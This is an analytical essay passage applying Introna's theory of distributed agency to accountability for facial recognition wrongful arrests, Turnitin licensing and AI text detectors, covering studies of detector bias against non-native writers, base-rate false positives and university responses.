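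Wrongful arrests in the United States also involve what people did after the software returned a name. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases by March 2026. Police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. An officer could have caught the mistake by comparing the video with her.

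These cases fit Introna's later view of action but fit his account of self-government badly, because people in a police database don't know their similarity scores and could do little about them if they did. Even Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, was unaware of the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it expressed disappointment that nobody had mentioned the problem, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The 2004 idea of a silent technology explains this better than governmentality does.

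## Accountability, practical guidance and AI governance

Introna's later view of action fits cases like Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest, to which both software and police officers contributed. But critics can object that it leaves nobody to blame and gives regulators little guidance.

### Whose action was it?

In his 2016 article, Introna writes that agency is "never owned or original to any actor". But people must decide whose act it was before they can blame someone for it. For Introna, that depends on where an observer makes the agential cut, and this choice is more or less arbitrary. It seems to follow that blame is more or less arbitrary too, so anyone accused could reply that the cut belongs somewhere else.

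Introna gives the example of informed consent, in which users, companies and default settings all play a part. Some researchers want designers to build informed consent into the software, which would make designers partly responsible for it. Even when a user clearly consents, it may remain uncertain whether the company can give the data to a government. Introna concludes that agency "is continually being displaced", and that finding out who is responsible takes expertise, time and the involvement of several parties. Companies are usually better able to do this than their users.

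A current dispute about Turnitin follows the same pattern, although Introna does not make the comparison himself. Reilly (2026) reports in *Turnitin proposal to train AI on student work draws criticism* that Turnitin proposed to change its user licence so that it could train AI models on students' work. Queen's University in Canada said that students keep their copyright under the current agreement. It added that Turnitin had promised not to change the university's terms before 1 September 2027, and to give at least 30 days' notice of later changes. A student who objects might hear that the lecturer chose to use the software, the university agreed to the licence and Turnitin wrote it. Introna had already noted in 2014 that Turnitin uses stored essays to provide the service it sells, and that universities asked students to sign agreements allowing this.

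Still, each party to the licence made a decision that an outsider can identify. This suggests a weakness in the objection, because the many boundaries an observer can draw around an action need not be equally good for every purpose. Introna calls the choice of boundary arbitrary when he asks what a piece of code is doing. Blame is a narrower question, usually about who knew of a risk and could have prevented it.

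Philosophers also discuss a "responsibility gap", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* attributes to Matthias. He argued that the less people can control a complex computer system, the less they can reasonably be held responsible for what it does. Building simpler systems would narrow this gap but would not remove the difficulty Introna describes, because he makes the same point about a sorting program of about twenty lines.

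### Johnson, Martin and Mutch

Deborah Johnson, then at the University of Virginia, defended a more traditional view. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argued that computers have moral importance but are not moral agents. On the standard account she used, an action has five parts:

- an agent has beliefs, desires and an intention to act
- the agent does something outwardly
- the mental state causes the behaviour
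- the behaviour has an effect
- the effect falls on someone it can help or harm

Computers can satisfy the last four conditions, but they lack an intention to act that comes from freedom. However, designers build their own purposes into a system, so that it is ready to respond to an input in a certain way.

Johnson gives the example of a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Nobody intended to kill that child, and the mine explodes on its own. But someone designed it to explode under pressure, and soldiers chose to put it there. She applies the same reasoning to a program that learns better ways of breaking into computers. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it will do, but that means only that they took a risk.

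Johnson was criticising people who treated computers as independent moral agents, and she wrote well before Introna's articles of 2014 and 2016. Although their terms differ, both think that people must mentally remove a computer from the practices that give it meaning in order to pick it out as a separate object. But Johnson adds that a description that leaves out the designers and users is useless for deciding about moral agency. This gives her a reason to prefer some boundaries to others, which Introna's account of the cut lacks.

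Kirsten Martin, a business ethicist, turned a similar concern into a principle for companies. In *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, Martin (2017) argued that a firm is responsible for how its algorithm divides a decision between people and software. If the design prevents individuals from taking responsibility, the firm must answer for the results. In *Designing Ethical Algorithms*, Martin added that developers who make an algorithm inscrutable may become accountable for the algorithm's part in a decision. Her argument concerns the duties of firms, whatever theory of agency one holds. Her principle would count against a company that asks users to consent to terms they can't understand, because the company has decided how small a part they will play.

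In 2013, Alistair Mutch criticised sociomateriality, the wider approach that treats the social and the material as inseparable, for neglecting "the specificity of the systems involved". Carrigan (2016) quotes and endorses this critique in *theorising socio-materiality*. Mutch wanted researchers to distinguish between people and technology so that they could study how each affects the other over time.

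The complaint about neglected systems does not fit Introna well. In 2014 he described experiments in which Turnitin missed a 300-word passage with roughly every seventh to tenth word changed, but caught 26 consecutive unaltered words. Mutch's point about time is harder to answer. Introna says that fees, software and students' habits all shape one another, but he has no method for working out how much each contributed to an outcome such as ghostwriting. Assigning blame often requires that kind of comparison, because it depends on whether the harm would have happened without a particular decision.

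Scott and Orlikowski (2013), in *Sociomateriality*, replied to Mutch mainly by defending a plurality of theories, and warned that ruling out new perspectives would weaken the field. Their plea for tolerance is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone compare causes. Faulkner and Runde, writing on the same approach, accepted parts of the idea of agential cuts but doubted that objects depend on observers as much as its supporters say.

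### Introna's reply

Introna discussed Johnson in 2014 and accepted that a society must hold people responsible in order to organise and regulate itself. But he disagreed that if only people can be held to account, then all action starts with people. In his view, a court that blames a designer is making a justified practical decision, but has not found the single place where the action began.

He also drew on Karen Barad, who connects responsibility with the "marks" that practices leave on bodies and holds people responsible for the practices they help to shape. In a university, a decision about what counts as misconduct can leave a student with a record of it. On Barad's view, the people who make that decision are responsible for its effects.

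Suppose a lecturer accuses a student of cheating because a program flagged her essay, but she wrote it herself. The university could blame the lecturer for trusting the program without checking, the managers who bought it, or the company that sold it. Under Barad's principle, the university must justify its choice and consider who benefits from it. But the principle does not determine who should apologise, pay compensation or lose a contract. It creates a duty to examine how an institution assigns liability. Anyone who wants a rule for assigning liability also needs something like Martin's principle.

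The combination is coherent, since people can share in producing an action and still have unequal duties. Crowley makes a related argument in *Accidental Agents*, that political agency can be both distributed and decisive, although critics often say that theories of distributed agency have no practical use in politics. The philosopher Philip Brey, whose suggestions Introna had used for disclosive ethics, offered a different solution. Brey (2014) called the morally significant parts of a network "moral factors", a term that covers people and objects without making every object an agent. An investigator using this term could say that a detector contributed to a false accusation but still blame only people.

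### From diagnosis to guidance

The second objection is that Introna diagnoses problems without saying what to do about them. In his 2016 article, he declines to judge plagiarism and ends by calling governing "an open-ended becoming". A university deciding whether to renew its Turnitin contract would find no answer there. It also wouldn't know when to stop adding oversight, since whatever governs the software may need governing too.

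The criticism is less fair to his work of 2014, which does make recommendations. Introna wanted designers to build values into technology and make its workings more visible, and he asked users and institutions to develop better practices and better ways of talking about them. He thought these changes had to happen together because each affects the others. He admitted that the suggestions were incomplete. They also come without priorities or costs, so an administrator with a limited budget would not know which to adopt first. The commentary *Beyond mystery* similarly argues that critical scholars of algorithms in general must go beyond denouncing the lack of accountability and deal with standards and regulations too.

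The approach does provide a set of questions. Introna says an important one is what an algorithm imparts to the practice around it. His Turnitin case suggests others, though he never sets them out as a checklist. A regulator could ask who defined the problem, what the software actually measures, who treats the result as proof, and how people change their behaviour to get a better result. It could then check whether those changes bring the original problem back. An ordinary accuracy test would cover only part of this.

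### What an AI detector measures

AI text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote an essay, are the successors to the software Introna studied. His 2014 and 2016 articles predate ChatGPT, so applying his questions to these detectors extends his argument.

In November 2026, England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, and the organisation Advance HE published research that drew on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. They found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement of their own, as Goldbach (2026) reports in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*. This gives universities a reason to act, but it does not show that detection is the right response.

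Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism detection tools, explains that a plagiarism checker could show the copied sentence and its source, while an AI detector gives a number without an explanation. A student with a high similarity score can show that the matching text is a properly marked quotation, but students have no such evidence to examine when an AI detector flags their work. Openness about evidence therefore matters more here than Introna's reservations about transparency might suggest.

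Some detectors use perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The model reads the text from left to right and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that comes next. If the N probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N).

If the model gave every word a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4; at one in twenty, it would be 20. Text from a language model tends to score low because the model mostly produces likely words. Text by a person writing in a second language with a limited vocabulary may also score low.

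### The evidence on non-native writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students taking an English test and 88 by American eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1 percent of the American ones. These figures still dominate the debate. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) begins with them, and Goldbach cites them through that post. But the test was small, and it compared candidates in a language exam with schoolchildren, so differences in age and task may account for some of the gap.

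Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and got a different result. Non-native writers' texts were harder for the model to predict than native writers' texts, apparently because the effect of grammatical errors outweighed that of limited vocabulary. Three kinds of detector, one of them commercial, showed no systematic bias against non-native writers. But universities should worry about the simplest detector's false positives. It was about 99 percent accurate on texts like those used to train it, but it labelled 80 percent of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, written before ChatGPT existed, as AI-generated.

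The largest recent test, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each in its original version and as corrected by a professional editor. The documents came from a company that edits academic English, where one of the researchers works. For those from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treated as human work, the false alarm rate depended almost entirely on the detector. Four detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of the originals, three flagged between 16 and 26 percent, and six flagged at least 88 percent.

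Editing lowered false alarms from 16.7 to 7.6 percent for a detector called MAGE but raised them from 25.2 to 31.6 percent for Fast-DetectGPT. The writers and content had not changed, so these detectors must respond partly to style. Park and colleagues had no native writers for comparison and did not test Turnitin's detector, so their study can't show how biased the software in a particular university is.

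*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports Turnitin's claim that its false alarms differ significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI. Together, this evidence rules out the claim that detectors always disadvantage non-native writers. It also means that a university can't rely on a reassuring result from another detector, language or type of text.

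### What universities did with the score

Even a low error rate produces many false accusations when a university checks every assignment. Washington State University's detector examined nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). Assuming a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the university estimated that the detector had probably wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of them. The university cancelled the contract in February.

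A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written assignments can be wrong about far more than 1 percent of the assignments it flags. Suppose AI wrote one in ten of 150,000 assignments and the detector caught 80 percent of those. It would flag 12,000 AI-written assignments and 1,350 human-written ones, so about one flag in ten would be wrong. If AI wrote only one in a hundred, the detector would flag 1,200 AI-written assignments and 1,485 human-written ones, and more than half the flags would be wrong. A lecturer who sees only the score can't tell which case applies.

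Washington State also provides evidence against Introna's generalisation that disciplinary hearings treat a Turnitin similarity report as definitive. Between 2023 and 2025, the university's hearing boards found the student "not responsible" in a third of the AI cases they heard, because the detector was the only evidence. Those students still had to go through a hearing.

Other universities have avoided detectors or switched them off. Token Runner quotes Vanderbilt's August 2023 decision to disable Turnitin's AI detection, and Yale's statement that it has disabled the feature too. The University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to offer a detector across the institution, and Cornell thinks detection is unlikely to provide a workable solution.

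Orion Newby sued Adelphi University after Turnitin's detector marked his paper as entirely AI-written, and he won (CT Mirror, 2026). Newby maintained that two other detectors had classified the paper as human-written. The case shows that a university can be held responsible for an accusation even when a company's software helped to produce it. This weakens the objection that shared agency must leave nobody to blame. Under Martin's principle, the seller would also be responsible for supplying a score that neither the lecturer nor the student could check.

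### How students and teachers may adapt

Introna's approach is most useful for studying how people adapt. Liang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the Chinese students' essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the detectors then flagged far fewer of them, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors wrongly flagged more of them. An honest student who fears a false accusation could therefore have a reason to use AI to make her work look human. The experiment did not show that students do this, but it shows how detection could encourage the conduct it is supposed to stop, much as Introna suspected that Turnitin encouraged ghostwriting.

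Goldbach wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work as well as the finished essay. This would give lecturers better evidence than an unexplained score. But if drafts earn marks or protect against accusations, some students will write them after finishing the essay or ask a language model to write them. Introna's argument doesn't justify rejecting the reform for this reason, but it does give universities reason to compare drafts with what students can explain in person, and to check after a year or two whether keeping drafts has changed how students write or only what they hand in.
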